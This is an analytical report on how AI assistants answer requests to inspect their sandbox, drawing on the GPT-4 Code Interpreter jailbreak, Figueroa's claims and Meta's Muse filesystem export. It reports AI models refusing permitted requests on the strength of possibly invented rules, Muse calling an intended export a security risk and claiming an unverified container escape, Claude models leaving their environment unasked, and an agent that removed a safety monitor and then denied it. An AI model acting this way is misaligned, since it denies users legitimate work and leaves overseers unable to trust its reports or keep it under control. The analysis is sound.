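# How an AI assistant should respond when users ask it to inspect its own execution environment

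## What an assistant's execution environment is and what users ask about it

An AI assistant that can run code does so on a real or virtual computer that is separate from the language model. This computer, with its files, settings and network access, is the assistant's execution environment. The provider, the company that trains the model and usually runs the computer too, usually isolates the environment so that what happens inside cannot affect systems outside. An environment isolated this way is called a sandbox. Sandboxes are commonly built as containers, which share the host machine's operating system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware), or as virtual machines, which run their own kernel. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sandbox as an Ubuntu Linux system in a container, where the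 model can run any terminal command, create and change files, and reach the network. Many commercial sandboxes restrict or remove network access.

Users ask about this computer for many reasons. A programmer whose script fails wants to know which version of Python is running, and someone who uploaded a spreadsheet wants to know whether it arrived. Others are curious. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, the software developer Willison (2026) describes asking ChatGPT what one of its tools did and how its sandbox could install software without open internet access. A few users want much more, even a copy of the root filesystem, the complete tree of files that the operating system sees. A model that explores or leaves its environment without being asked, as some Claude models did according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*,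 raises a different question.

### One request, step by step

A language model only produces text, so when an assistant "runs a command", the model writes the command and another program executes it. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes this process for OpenAI's hosted containers, where the platform runs the command the model proposes and sends the output back to the model. Engineers use the term "harness" for the program that passes messages between the model and the platform.

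Suppose a user asks, "which Python packages are installed?" (Packages are bundles of ready-made code that other programs can load.) The harness first assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model will read. The context includes the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the earlier conversation and the new question. The system prompt holds instructions from the provider or from the developer, the person or business that builds a product on the model.

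The model now either writes a final reply or requests a tool, as Bolin (2026) explains for OpenAI's coding agent Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The user asked which packages are on this particular computer, so it makes sense to check rather than guess from training what such computers usually have. The model writes a short structured message that names the shell tool (a shell is a program that accepts typed commands) and contains the standard command for listing Python packages.

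The harness forwards the command to the container, and the container runs it. Claude's version of this feature, documented in Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, returns the normal output, any error messages, and a return code, which is zero if the command succeeded and nonzero if it failed. Here the output is a long column of package names and version numbers. The harness adds it to the context and queries the model again. The model may request a second command, perhaps because the computer has two copies of Python. Otherwise it writes its answer. In Codex, a message to the user ends the loop. In Cheng and colleagues' set-up, the loop ends when the model calls a tool named "finish" or reaches a maximum number of turns.

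Even a request this small can get a wrong answer. OpenAI's platform lets the model cap the length of a command's output, and Xu and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-character limit that keeps the beginning and the end and marks where text was removed. If a package list is cut this way and the model overlooks the mark, it could tell the user that an installed package is missing. The user often reads only the model's account of the output, though some products also show the raw log.

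This disclosure carries very little risk. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Code execution tool* gave developers almost the same request as a sample to copy: "Check the Python version and list installed packages." The current edition lists the operating system, the Python version, the 5 GiB of memory and the main libraries, including pandas and NumPy, so a truthful answer in that sandbox adds little to what Anthropic has already published.

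### What the environment can hold

Packages are a small part of what is on the disk, which also holds the user's files. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, which lets models write and run Python, automatically copies any file in the model's input into the container. The charts and tables that the model produces are stored there too. The disk also contains system files, including the operating system, the programming languages and their libraries. Most of these system files are public software. Cheng and colleagues used a single general-purpose image of about 1.1 GB for every task.

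Some of the files come from the provider, and may include code that supports the tools and instructions for the model on how to make a spreadsheet or fill in a PDF form. Occasionally the environment contains much more of the provider's system. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design for a hosted agent service in which the harness, the session log and the sandbox shared one container. Anthropic later moved the harness and the log out, mostly because the whole session was lost when the container failed.

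Developers also add their own files. Xu and colleagues advise them to put large inputs and small databases in the container instead of pasting them into the prompt, so that the model can look up the relevant rows of a table when a user asks about falling sales. That user may have no right to see the rest of the table, which is one reason to consider the developer's files separately.

The environment also includes environment variables, which are named settings that running programs can read. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists them among the things a user of its cloud coding agent can set, along with the level of network access and a script that runs before the agent starts. Environment variables sometimes contain credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system. Designs differ a lot in how close a real credential gets to the model. OpenAI warns developers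 who host their own environments that code written by the agent can read the key that connects the environment to OpenAI's service, and tells them to keep their more powerful application key elsewhere. In the cloud version of Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, secrets are available during setup and removed before the agent starts. The containers that Xu and colleagues describe hold only placeholders, and a separate proxy swaps in the real value when a request leaves for an approved address. So the appearance of a string that looks like a password isn't enough to tell whether it is a working credential or a placeholder.

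Memory notes and logs are easier to overlook. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes notes for its own later use, such as build commands and the user's preferences, and stores them as plain text that the user can edit or delete. It also saves transcripts in plaintext files on disk, which it deletes after 30 days by default. These transcripts include anything that passes through a tool, such as file contents and command output, so a copy of a secret that the model read once can remain on disk for weeks.

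### Where the instructions are

People who ask an assistant to search its disk often hope to find the system prompt, but it usually isn't there. The system prompt has to be in the model's context, which is all the model uses to generate a reply, and doesn't have to be stored in the sandbox. The prompt and the sandbox can be on different machines. Bolin notes that when Codex sends a request to OpenAI, the server controls the content of the system message, while the software on the user's side supplies the tool descriptions and the other instructions. A complete search of the user's disk would not find that system message. A model could also recite its system prompt without running a command, so asking to see the files and asking to see the system prompt are separate requests, even when a user makes both in one sentence.

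Codex also inserts messages into the model's context. These include the current folder, the type of shell, and what the sandbox permits, so the model can answer some questions about its environment without inspecting it.

This separation has weakened because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) at a time, and every instruction uses some of them. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes a workaround. A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference material for one kind of task. Only its name and a short description go into the system prompt, where they take up roughly 100 tokens. If a request matches the description, the model opens the main instruction file, which should stay under 5,000 tokens, and it opens further files only when those instructions point to them. The model can also run a script without reading it,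 in which case only the script's output enters the context.

Files are also useful because they persist between sessions. A new session of Claude Code starts with an empty context, so users write standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads each time. Anthropic specifies that the model receives this text as a user message after the system prompt, and that strict compliance isn't guaranteed. When a conversation grows so long that the agent must compress its context, the agent rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, but it may lose instructions that the user gave only in conversation.

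Listing an agent's files can therefore turn up real instructions. The user wrote some of them, and others belong to a provider or developer who may or may not mind the user reading them. The model cannot always tell from a file's location which case applies.

### Listing, reading and sending

The word "probe" covers three acts with different consequences. Listing shows that something exists, with its name, size and date. Reading brings its contents into the model's context. Sending copies it to another computer.

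Sample outputs in Anthropic's documentation show the first two acts on similar files. In one, a directory listing shows a file named config.json that is 180 bytes long. In another, the model opens a config.json and sees one setting with its value and a switch for debugging mode. Those contents are trivial, but if the file had held a database password, reading it would have exposed the password, while listing it would still have been harmless.

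Anthropic's container allows no outbound network requests, so the model returns a file to the requester by copying it into a designated output folder. The platform collects the folder's contents when the command ends, and everything else stays in the container. A user downloading a chart that the model has just drawn is an acceptable transfer of this kind. Exfiltration is the narrower case of moving data out of an environment to a place where its owner did not agree to send it.

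In practice, listing, reading and sending can overlap. A command that lists environment variables normally prints their values too, so it also reads them. When Codex reads a file on a user's laptop, the text becomes part of the next request to the server that runs the model; Bolin's example shows this with the opening lines of a README file. Users of such a tool have more or less accepted this for their source code, but they may not have considered that reading a file full of passwords also copies it to another company's computers.

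### Four settings

Whose files these are, and who suffers if they get out, depends heavily on where the environment runs.

The most familiar setting is a temporary hosted sandbox, such as the one behind ChatGPT. In claude.ai, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's infrastructure, with a filesystem that lasts for one session. OpenAI discards the data in a Code Interpreter container after 20 minutes without use. With Anthropic's API, each request gets a new container unless the developer asks for an earlier one, which can last up to 30 days. Users risk only what they uploaded. Anthropic says its own security concern here is protecting its infrastructure and keeping customers separate from one another.

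A newer arrangement assigns each user a persistent cloud computer. For example, Meta (2026) runs its personal agent, Muse, on a dedicated virtual machine that holds both the agent and the person's data. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* also describes the setup as private to each person but on Meta's infrastructure. After a few months, such a machine may hold far more about its user than any single upload would, along with software that the provider installed and may regard as its own.

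When an assistant runs in a developer's sandbox behind a product, the user and the owner of the files are usually strangers. A shopper talking to a store's assistant has no obvious claim to the store's scripts, database or settings, and cannot see how carefully the developer separated them from the model. A user can learn a little about how the product works even from the package list, though rarely anything that matters.

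When an assistant runs on the user's own machine, the provider has little to hide. Claude Code and the local version of Codex work with the user's files, and the user could type the same commands without any assistant. The danger is instead to the user, whose real credentials and private documents are within reach, and to anyone else whose data is on the disk. Some products limit this access. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine on the desktop, where the only host files it can access are those in the folder the user selected and the agent's own settings folder. Many people work on a laptop that belongs to their employer, and Claude Code lets an organisation install an instruction file there that individual settings cannot exclude.

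An assistant can have two of these environments at once. A developer may give Claude a shell on the user's computer while Anthropic's hosted container is also on. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude sometimes picks the wrong one or acts as if they shared files. With both available, the question about Python packages has two correct answers, and the model has to work out which computer the user means.

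## What companies let users see in ChatGPT and Muse

OpenAI and Meta have both had to confirm publicly that users may look through the computer on which their assistant runs. OpenAI did so for ChatGPT's code interpreter in 2023, and Meta did so for Muse in September 2026, about two weeks after launching it. In both products, the model sometimes refused requests that the company allowed, and people outside the company mistook the refusals for company rules.

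### A note in ChatGPT's sandbox

In the spring of 2023 OpenAI gave some ChatGPT users an early version of Code Interpreter, as a plugin for GPT-4. One of them spent about 20 hours that May testing its limits and described the results in *Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter*. The tester collected the rules that GPT-4 consistently gave for itself, then looked for ways to make it break them. By its own description, GPT-4 could use only two folders and couldn't run system commands, but it could read nearly every file on the machine, including Linux system files and a folder with "internal" in its name, and could write outside the two folders. GPT-4 refused most requests that conflicted with its stated rules, but the tester found the refusals easy to get around.

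One of the files was a README in which OpenAI thanked people for using the plugin and explained that each user had a sandboxed operating system, "so it's expected that you can see and modify files on this system."

GPT-4 had probably never read this note. When a reader asked whether the model loaded any files at the start of a session, the tester replied that it didn't seem to. The permission in the note therefore probably had no effect on the model's behaviour. The note didn't help many users either, because anyone who accepted GPT-4's first refusal would never have reached the file that made the refusal unnecessary.

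The source of GPT-4's rules is less clear. The tester suspected that OpenAI had written them into the model's instructions, because GPT-4 repeated them so reliably. One commenter objected that GPT-4 could have made them up when asked. The tester, who had never seen the instructions, agreed this was possible and expected at least a third of the rules to be made up. Another commenter thought OpenAI was deliberately giving the model false limits as an easy way to stop most users from using too many resources.

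An unnamed commenter who claimed to have helped build the feature gave the most informative reply. According to this person, OpenAI never intended the model or the Python interpreter to act as a security boundary. The sandbox held nothing private, and OpenAI didn't mind users reading even the code that ran the service. Many of the refusals that the tester had interpreted as security measures were "unwanted", and the team was trying to make the model more flexible. The commenter said the folder limits were meant to guide the model and keep it from messing up the machine. The block on internet access was meant to protect other people, and the sandbox enforced it whatever the model did.

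The commenter's identity is unconfirmed, but the account is consistent with the README and OpenAI's later statements. If it's right, GPT-4 mistook practical advice about where to work for a ban on looking anywhere else. A model can easily make this mistake because an instruction to keep files in one folder rarely includes the reason.

The tester knew about the README but still thought some of the findings were vulnerabilities. A user could estimate how many sandboxes OpenAI could run at once from their network addresses, and could fill more than 80 GB of disk space within minutes. Files from one conversation also turned up in another. Several commenters were unimpressed because anyone who rents a virtual machine can learn much the same about its hardware. The leftover files were a more significant finding. The commenter who claimed to have built the feature conceded that they were surprising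 and explained that OpenAI gave each user a single sandbox, shared by all of that user's conversations. The tester never saw two users on the same machine. Still, a user who trusted GPT-4's assurance that nothing carried over between conversations could have unknowingly left a sensitive file on the disk.

In the comments, one reader took the findings as a sign that OpenAI lacked a security mindset, the habit of designing for a determined attacker. Another replied that a company has this mindset if it expects users to get past the model and builds the sandbox accordingly. The first reader then withdrew the judgement as premature. The second reader had the stronger argument, provided that the sandbox's outer wall was secure, which nobody in the discussion could test.

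A developer later had a similar but milder experience with OpenAI's programming interface. In *Hijacked the OpenAI Assistant Code Interpreter Successfully?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, the developer posted a list of files from the sandbox, obtained simply by asking for it, and asked whether it raised security concerns. One member wondered whether the model had hallucinated the list. Others suggested reading the README. After the developer found it, a member marked that post as the solution and added that OpenAI was aware and that a user could do no damage in a sandbox.

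### OpenAI's bug bounty rule and Figueroa's objection

OpenAI states its policy more formally in the rules of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* quotes the rule, which puts running code inside the Python sandbox out of scope because "This is an intended product feature." Anyone who believes they have run code outside the sandbox must submit identifying details of the system they reached. The rule describes what those details look like inside the sandbox, so that people can recognise a false alarm before they report it.

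OpenAI therefore wants reports from people who break out of the sandbox, but isn't interested in paying people who look around inside it. One commenter on the 2023 post had already reported a case of looking around to the bug bounty. GPT-4 had at first refused to hand over files from a folder that held the tool's own code, but the commenter got them anyway. The commenter was told it wasn't a bug.

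Willison called the rule's description of Code Interpreter "significantly more useful than their official documentation". This was a problem for ordinary users, because the best public account of what they could do in the sandbox was on a page for security researchers, and the most user-friendly one was inside the sandbox.

The gap in the documentation became a public dispute in November 2024. Marco Figueroa, who manages bug bounty programmes for generative AI at Mozilla, had asked ChatGPT to tidy up some Python code and received an error about a missing directory. He wondered whether there was a file system behind the chat window, so he asked for a list of its files and got one. According to Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*, he then uploaded files to the sandbox, located them, moved them and executed them.

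Figueroa told Dark Reading that he considered this "a pure design flaw". He said none of it was documented, and he expected that someone would eventually use the exposed information to find an unknown vulnerability and break out of the sandbox. He had found everything by following up an error, which is also how attackers find bugs, and an attacker who got stuck could ask the model for help. OpenAI replied that it didn't consider any of this a vulnerability or unexpected behaviour, and that his research contained "technical inaccuracies", and Dark Reading asked for specifics.

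Willison mostly sided with OpenAI. He saw little in Figueroa's findings that felt like a security vulnerability, because Code Interpreter exists to let users run code, and code can list files and package them for download. His one exception was the files that people attach to custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT they set up for others to use. Figueroa's write-up was milder than his remarks to the press. In it, he described the sandbox as a deliberate, contained environment and not a security flaw. He also said that the container allowed much more than he was free to publish. If so, the unpublished findings might change this assessment, but they can't count for much until someone can examine them.

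The disagreement is over whether hiding the sandbox from users would make it safer. Figueroa is right that an attacker would rather know a system's layout than guess at it, but ChatGPT can't keep the layout secret by refusing to describe it, because any program it runs for the user can read the same files. A commenter on the 2023 post had already argued that a company that lets people run arbitrary Python can't expect a language model to control what the code does, and should assume that the user has full control of the machine. A refusal mostly stops people who ask directly and accept the answer, who are also the people least likely to attack anything.

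OpenAI's policy seems reasonable for a temporary sandbox, as long as the company actually keeps secrets out of it. Figueroa's complaint about the documentation is stronger than his security argument. He is an engineer who works on bug bounties, yet when an error message led him to an intended feature, he concluded that he had found a flaw. Most users would have known even less about how to interpret what they found.

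### The files that Muse sent to Peter James

Meta advertises the machine that runs Muse as the user's own. Sheasha (2026) told users in the company's launch statement, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, "You and your Muse share your own dedicated computer in the cloud." Many reviewers liked this. Reece (2026) noted in *Muse's mission* that Meta was praised for giving everyone an 8 GB server, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT Work came with one too, though hardly anyone knew.

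On 22 September 2026, two weeks after the launch, James (2026) described in *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* how he had asked Muse to archive the files it could see and send them to his own online storage. Muse did so. The archive was about 2.7 GB, or 6.8 GB unpacked, and appeared to contain the whole root filesystem of the Linux environment that Meta had assigned to his session.

Much of this was ordinary Ubuntu software. Some of it concerned James, such as the plain text files where Muse keeps facts, preferences and commitments. There were also 113 records of subagents, which Muse launches to handle parts of a job, and detailed logs of what they did.

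The rest came from Meta, and it made the export newsworthy. About 20 documents explained how Muse handles things like payments, credentials, browsing and scheduling. James counted roughly 68 folders of skills for services ranging from Google Workspace to travel and shopping, and 18 files that set up the container, including the scripts that build and start it. He also found templates and code for the apps that Muse builds for its users. Two configuration files listed services that Muse couldn't yet connect to, including Slack and Dropbox, which suggested what Meta planned to release. Meta had even included a copy of OpenAI's Codex, apparently just to use a sandboxing tool that comes with it.

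The archive also contained SSH key files. SSH is a standard way to log in to another computer, and a working private key can replace a password. James didn't establish whether these keys were active or what they would have opened, so they could have been anything from harmless leftovers to a serious lapse.

James also noted that he hadn't reconciled Muse's figure of 2.86 GB for the size of the archive with his own. He described Muse's claim in the same conversation about escaping from its container as unverified, and added that he hadn't demonstrated any escape. The setup files showed him fairly clearly how Meta had assembled his environment, but they didn't allow him to audit the whole service or prove anything about the systems outside that environment.

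James reported the export to Meta's bug bounty program and contacted several employees. He was concerned that internal files and sensitive material could leave the environment through an ordinary conversation and a connected storage account. That claim is narrower than many headlines about a leaked filesystem would suggest. He didn't claim to have reached Meta's servers or anyone else's data, and he kept the archive, keys and session logs private.

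Muse gave opposite answers to users who made much the same request in the same week. The Verge covered the story on 24 September and tried the request on its own Muse. The details here come from Hermes (2026), *Meta's Muse Sent a Researcher Its Entire Filesystem*, a retelling by an AI-written blog, so they deserve some caution. Another developer, Jonny L. Saunders, had repeated the export and called it "extremely easy". The Verge's Muse refused and described the request as a security risk. When shown screenshots of the other exports, it backed down but still said it couldn't make a full copy.

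### Meta's reply

Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts compared Muse to a laptop, whose owner can see the files on it. Hermes quotes him as adding that exporting the data from a virtual machine does not give anyone privileged access to Meta's infrastructure or to other people's data. Nat Friedman of Meta Superintelligence Labs called the export "intended behaviour". Meta offered users a file browser a day after the first coverage.

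Meta had meanwhile classed James's bug bounty report as "Not Applicable". In Meta's *HACKER PLUS PROGRAM*, the terms of its rewards scheme for researchers, this label means that a report doesn't describe a valid security issue, for example because it is a false positive or out of scope. Meta could instead have filed the export under "Informative", its label for issues that carry little or no security risk.

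Two other cases from the same weeks show what Meta does treat as a security issue. An outside researcher used the same bug bounty to report a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. Meta then strengthened its warning to users, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that, before the launch, Meta's engineers found several vulnerabilities, at least one of which could have let an ordinary user escape the virtual machine and reach sensitive internal databases. Meta pays up to $300,000, its highest listed reward, for a report of this kind.

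These cases differ from James's export in whose data a person could reach. James received files from the machine Meta had given him. The flaw Reuters describes would have let a stranger into someone else's machine, and the one in Koebler's report would have let a user into Meta's own systems. OpenAI applies the same distinction in its bug bounty, though the two companies' products are very different.

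Roberts's assurance that an export gives no access to Meta's infrastructure holds only while the virtual machine's isolation works. Koebler also reports that Meta's own staff had found ways through that isolation a few weeks earlier, which they fixed before the launch. A source inside Meta still told him that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" and that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. This is one anonymous person's account, but internal posts that Koebler saw confirm that Meta rushed.

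The details of this case count against Figueroa's view, although someone who shares it could point out that Muse's isolation did have flaws and that Meta was letting users export details of the environment. Several of the flaws were in the Linux virtualisation software that Meta uses, and at least one was related to a flaw that had been public since July. An attacker could study all of that without an export from Muse. Meta's engineers responded by reducing what the agents could reach on the network and inside Meta, which would help whether or not an attacker had read the files in the archive.

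The comparison with a laptop fits James's own notes and the Ubuntu files. It fits the material Meta added less well, because people don't usually find a manufacturer's unannounced plans on a laptop. If Meta wants to keep the names of future connectors private, its only dependable option is to leave them out of the files it copies to every machine.

Hermes also objects that a laptop doesn't volunteer its contents to a visitor, but James was the signed-in user, asking for a copy of his own machine to be sent to his own account. The objection would be strong if somebody else could trigger the export, for instance by prompt injection (hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads). Saunders said that Muse had "almost no prompt injection resistance". If he was right, that is a much more serious problem than the export, but James's request isn't evidence either way.

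Meta's reply is weakest on the SSH keys. Sheasha had written at launch that the agent never sees real credentials, and if that was true in every case, the keys would be useless to anyone who copied them. James's findings neither confirm nor contradict this claim. Roberts's general assurance implies that the keys gave no access to Meta's systems, but a statement about the keys themselves would have been more convincing.

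### What the mismatches cost

In 2023 GPT-4 was stricter than OpenAI wanted it to be, and this affected some users more than others. The tester with 20 hours to spare eventually saw almost everything, but a user who wanted to check one system file to find out why a script had failed, and who believed the refusal, got nothing. That user may also have left with a wrong idea of what the product could do, and would have had no reason to try again.

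GPT-4's refusals mainly hurt OpenAI's reputation. They implied a restriction that the company hadn't set, so people who got past it thought they had broken in. *Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter* argues that OpenAI's security couldn't stop a moderately determined attacker, and that even fairly weak models can't reliably follow rules. The security argument is much weaker if OpenAI had always meant users to see the files. The argument about rules still partly holds, because GPT-4 stated certain rules as its own and then broke them, which is unreliable behaviour whether OpenAI wrote the rules or the model invented them. This may also have undermined later refusals, since users who learn that a model gives way when they rephrase a request have less reason to respect a refusal that protects someone.

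The events of November 2024 fit the pattern only in part. ChatGPT listed and moved the files as Figueroa asked, which OpenAI's bug bounty rules allow, so its behaviour matched the policy. But the documentation had fallen behind. OpenAI had to explain to the press that this was an intended feature, and Figueroa spent effort publicising something the company didn't intend to change. People who had put confidential files into a custom GPT were worse off, since they could lose something of value. OpenAI warned them in its documentation, but Figueroa thought many hadn't understood.

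Muse's behaviour was the hardest to defend because it was inconsistent. The Verge's tester couldn't get files that Meta says any user may see, and Muse gave security as the reason. Meta then contradicted its own product by announcing that exports were intended, and a sceptical reader could easily suspect that it had settled on this policy after the fact. Muse also made an unverified claim about a container escape. A less careful person than James might have published it as a breach, and Meta's security staff would have had to spend time disproving it.

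The suspicion about the timing is partly fair. OpenAI's README was on the disk before anyone complained, which is good evidence that the policy came first, whereas Meta's explicit statements came after James had published. Meta's launch statement, which refers to the user's own computer, does suggest the same policy, as does a bug bounty that reserves its highest reward for people who get out of the virtual machine. Meta's security engineers had therefore probably always expected users to see these files. It's less likely that anyone had made this clear to Muse, which would hardly have called the request a security risk if it had been told that Meta considered it harmless. Alternatively, Muse may have been trained or instructed to guard its files by people whose view differed from that of the people who answered the press.

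The file browser solves part of the problem, because users can open the folders directly without having to persuade Muse to show them. But people will still ask Muse, since that is what the product is for, and the file browser doesn't change the answers they get.

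## What published behaviour rules require of the model

OpenAI had not yet published general rules for how its models should behave in the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 refused requests that OpenAI allowed. It now publishes them in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a similar document for Claude, which it calls a constitution. Neither the October 2025 Spec nor the January 2026 constitution has a rule specifically about the sandbox, its files or its configuration, so a model asked to list a folder or copy a disk has to apply general rules about authority, confidentiality, honesty and caution.

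OpenAI released the current edition of the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Most questions about a sandbox fit that description fairly well. The new edition groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most of the rules changed less than the new grouping suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them philosophically and practically similar.

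These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which isn't always how the models do behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before it updated the Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### Whose instructions count

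OpenAI ranks instructions by who gives them, in what it calls the chain of command. In this scheme, a system prompt can contain system messages, which only OpenAI can write, and developer messages. The levels below come from the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), and Mowshowitz found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged a year later. The examples in the last column apply the levels to sandbox requests.

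| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec itself; nobody can override it | Don't expose private personal information |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Keep this folder of OpenAI's private |
| Developer | The developer, or a default in the Spec | Don't show customers the configuration files |
| User | The user, or a default in the Spec | Show me the configuration file |
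| Guideline | Weak defaults that context alone can override | Explain technical output briefly |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages | A note in a file that permits or forbids something |

To apply the ranking, the model first gathers every instruction that might be relevant. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. It should follow the rest. If a user asks which packages are installed and no higher-ranked instruction conflicts with the request, the model should run the command to list them.

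OpenAI also tells the model, in a passage about assuming good intentions, never to refuse a request "unless required to do so by the chain of command". A model therefore may not refuse to list a folder just because the request sounds like something a hacker would ask. It may refuse only if a rule requires it to, and the rule must come from someone with the authority to make it. If GPT-4 did invent its folder limits in 2023, an OpenAI model that did the same today would be violating the Spec.

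A higher-level instruction can conflict with a request without mentioning it. OpenAI's Model Spec asks the model to consider the purpose of an instruction as well as its wording. In one of its examples, a user asks a recipe app's assistant for sports news. The developer never banned sports, but OpenAI still wants the model to steer the user back to cooking, because the request is outside the app's purpose. A request to see the app's configuration file is arguably even further from that purpose.

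OpenAI gives tool results no authority, including files that grant permissions. Even if GPT-4 had opened the README in its sandbox, under today's chain of command the text would have counted as tool output, not as an instruction from OpenAI. The same holds for a file that begins "confidential, do not show to users". The rule is sensible because anyone who can write to the disk could leave such a note, and the Spec has several examples of attackers hiding instructions in content. The note can still be evidence of what someone wants, and OpenAI wants the model to consider what developers, users, third parties and OpenAI itself would plausibly prefer. A developer who labels a file confidential has given a fairly strong hint about that.

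A company that wants its model to know that sandbox files are open to users should therefore say so in a system message or in the Spec.

The ranking also works only if the model can distinguish users from developers, which it often can't. OpenAI acknowledges that a model behind a developer's application has no way to determine whether there is a separate end user. The person asking for the configuration file may be a customer, or the developer who wrote the file and is testing the product.

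### What the model may withhold

The Spec has a section on privileged information, meaning material that someone with authority wants kept from the user. In the 2025 edition, this includes OpenAI's unpublished policies, its system messages and the model's hidden chain of thought, which is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought because it may contain material that would violate the Spec and because competitors could learn from it.

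Developers decide what is privileged in their own messages, and OpenAI encourages them to mark it. If a developer hasn't, the model should generally treat the message as confidential but may share parts of it when this is clearly appropriate.

Two examples show how OpenAI expects the model to infer whether instructions should stay private when the developer hasn't said. In one, a company has told its customer service assistant when to offer a full refund and when to offer only a coupon. Customers who threaten to leave a bad review get the refund. If a user asks for the instructions word for word, the model should decline, because the user would learn that threatening a bad review gets a refund. In the other, a message gives the date when the model's training data ends and describes a Python tool, including its time limit and lack of internet access. The model should answer the user's questions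 about this message, because nothing in it suggests that anyone would want it hidden.

The Python example is the part of the Spec closest to the subject of this report. The message describes an execution environment, and OpenAI treats the description as ordinary information. It would be strange to let a model share a time limit it reads in a message but require it to refuse when it finds the same number by running a command. But the example is about a message, not files on a disk, so a cautious reading could limit it to messages.

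OpenAI is much firmer about lying. The model may politely refuse to discuss hidden instructions, but it must not state or imply that it has none when it does. It doesn't have to volunteer the details of its instructions or explain every refusal. If the user presses for a reason, it can withhold the real one but can't give a false or misleading one. Muse told The Verge's tester that exporting the files was a security risk, although Meta regarded exports as intended. If an OpenAI model had given that answer knowing its provider's policy, it would have broken this rule. If it didn't know the policy, it would only have been wrong, but it should have been less certain.

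In practice, declining to share instructions can come close to misleading the user. In the refund example, OpenAI accepts a reply in which the model says it is there to help with customer service and invites the user to describe a problem. This reply contains nothing false, but it doesn't tell the user that there are instructions or that the model has decided not to share them. Some users will recognise this as a refusal, but others will think the model misunderstood them and ask again.

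The confidentiality of system messages is also in some tension with another commitment in the Spec. For its own consumer products, OpenAI promises people "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior". OpenAI takes on most of this duty itself, mainly by publishing the Spec, and doesn't ask the model to fulfil it by reciting its prompt. That works for published rules but does little to help a user who runs into an unpublished restriction on the sandbox.

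OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in a smaller update in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Some differences between the October editions therefore predate the second one. The section's title is relevant to a common failure with sandboxes, in which a model tells a user that it cannot read a file when it has only decided not to.

### How far the model may go unasked

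Permission to inspect an environment covers only inspection. The 2025 Spec handles this with what OpenAI calls the scope of autonomy, an understanding between the model and the user about which steps the model may take, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. The product can set the scope in advance. For example, a user who turns on automatic code changes in a coding app has agreed to let the model edit files without asking each time. For a complicated task, the model can propose a scope and wait for the user's approval.

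The model must stay within the agreed scope even when going further seems likely to help the user. OpenAI compares this to the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that gives each program only the access its job requires. If the model can't finish the job inside the scope, it should tell the user and ask for a broader one. For example, if a user asks for the Python version and the model finds a folder of old logs that might explain a separate problem, it can mention the folder but shouldn't read the logs on its own initiative.

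OpenAI wanted scopes that software can check, so the Spec suggests a record with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Every scope needs a timer, after which the model stops until somebody confirms a new scope. Subagents must work within the same scope as the model that launched them. OpenAI also prohibits certain high-risk activities, such as hacking and acquiring resources, unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises them. A separate rule forbids the model to pursue aims of its own, such as accumulating credentials, so a model that finds a working key while listing a directory should not keep it for later.

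OpenAI also avoided requiring too many confirmations. If the scope were so narrow that the model had to ask before every trivial step, users would learn to approve everything automatically, and the confirmations would no longer protect them. Under the Spec, the model would be wrong to ask for permission before answering a harmless question, such as which packages are installed.

Within the scope, the model must control side effects, which are consequences beyond what the user asked for. OpenAI's examples include deleting a user's files, changing documents on other systems, expanding permissions, and sending a web request containing sensitive user data. The model should prefer steps it can undo and tell the user about those it can't. Listing a directory or reading a file usually has few side effects, but once the model has sent an archive to an outside storage account, nobody can reliably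 recall it.

The 2025 edition put the rule "Control and communicate side effects" at the root level, where no user or developer could override it. The 2026 edition makes it a user-level principle, according to the OpenAI changelog that Mowshowitz quotes. The change made him sad, though he also reports an assessment by Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

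Opus is probably right about most cases. The old edition's scope already included side effects that a user would accept, so a user could approve uploading a large archive by clearly asking for it. The change matters more when a user gives a blanket waiver, such as "do whatever you need to and don't check with me". In 2025 the model still formally had a duty to keep side effects small, which the user can now explicitly waive.

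Under the Spec's definitions, only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, so a loose request to "send me everything" doesn't obviously cover the passwords in an environment variable. The user also can't override a developer's restriction, which ranks higher. According to Mowshowitz, the new edition puts more emphasis on root rules against exposing private personal information and breaking the law, so the model shouldn't release another customer's records from a shared database even if the user waives the default.

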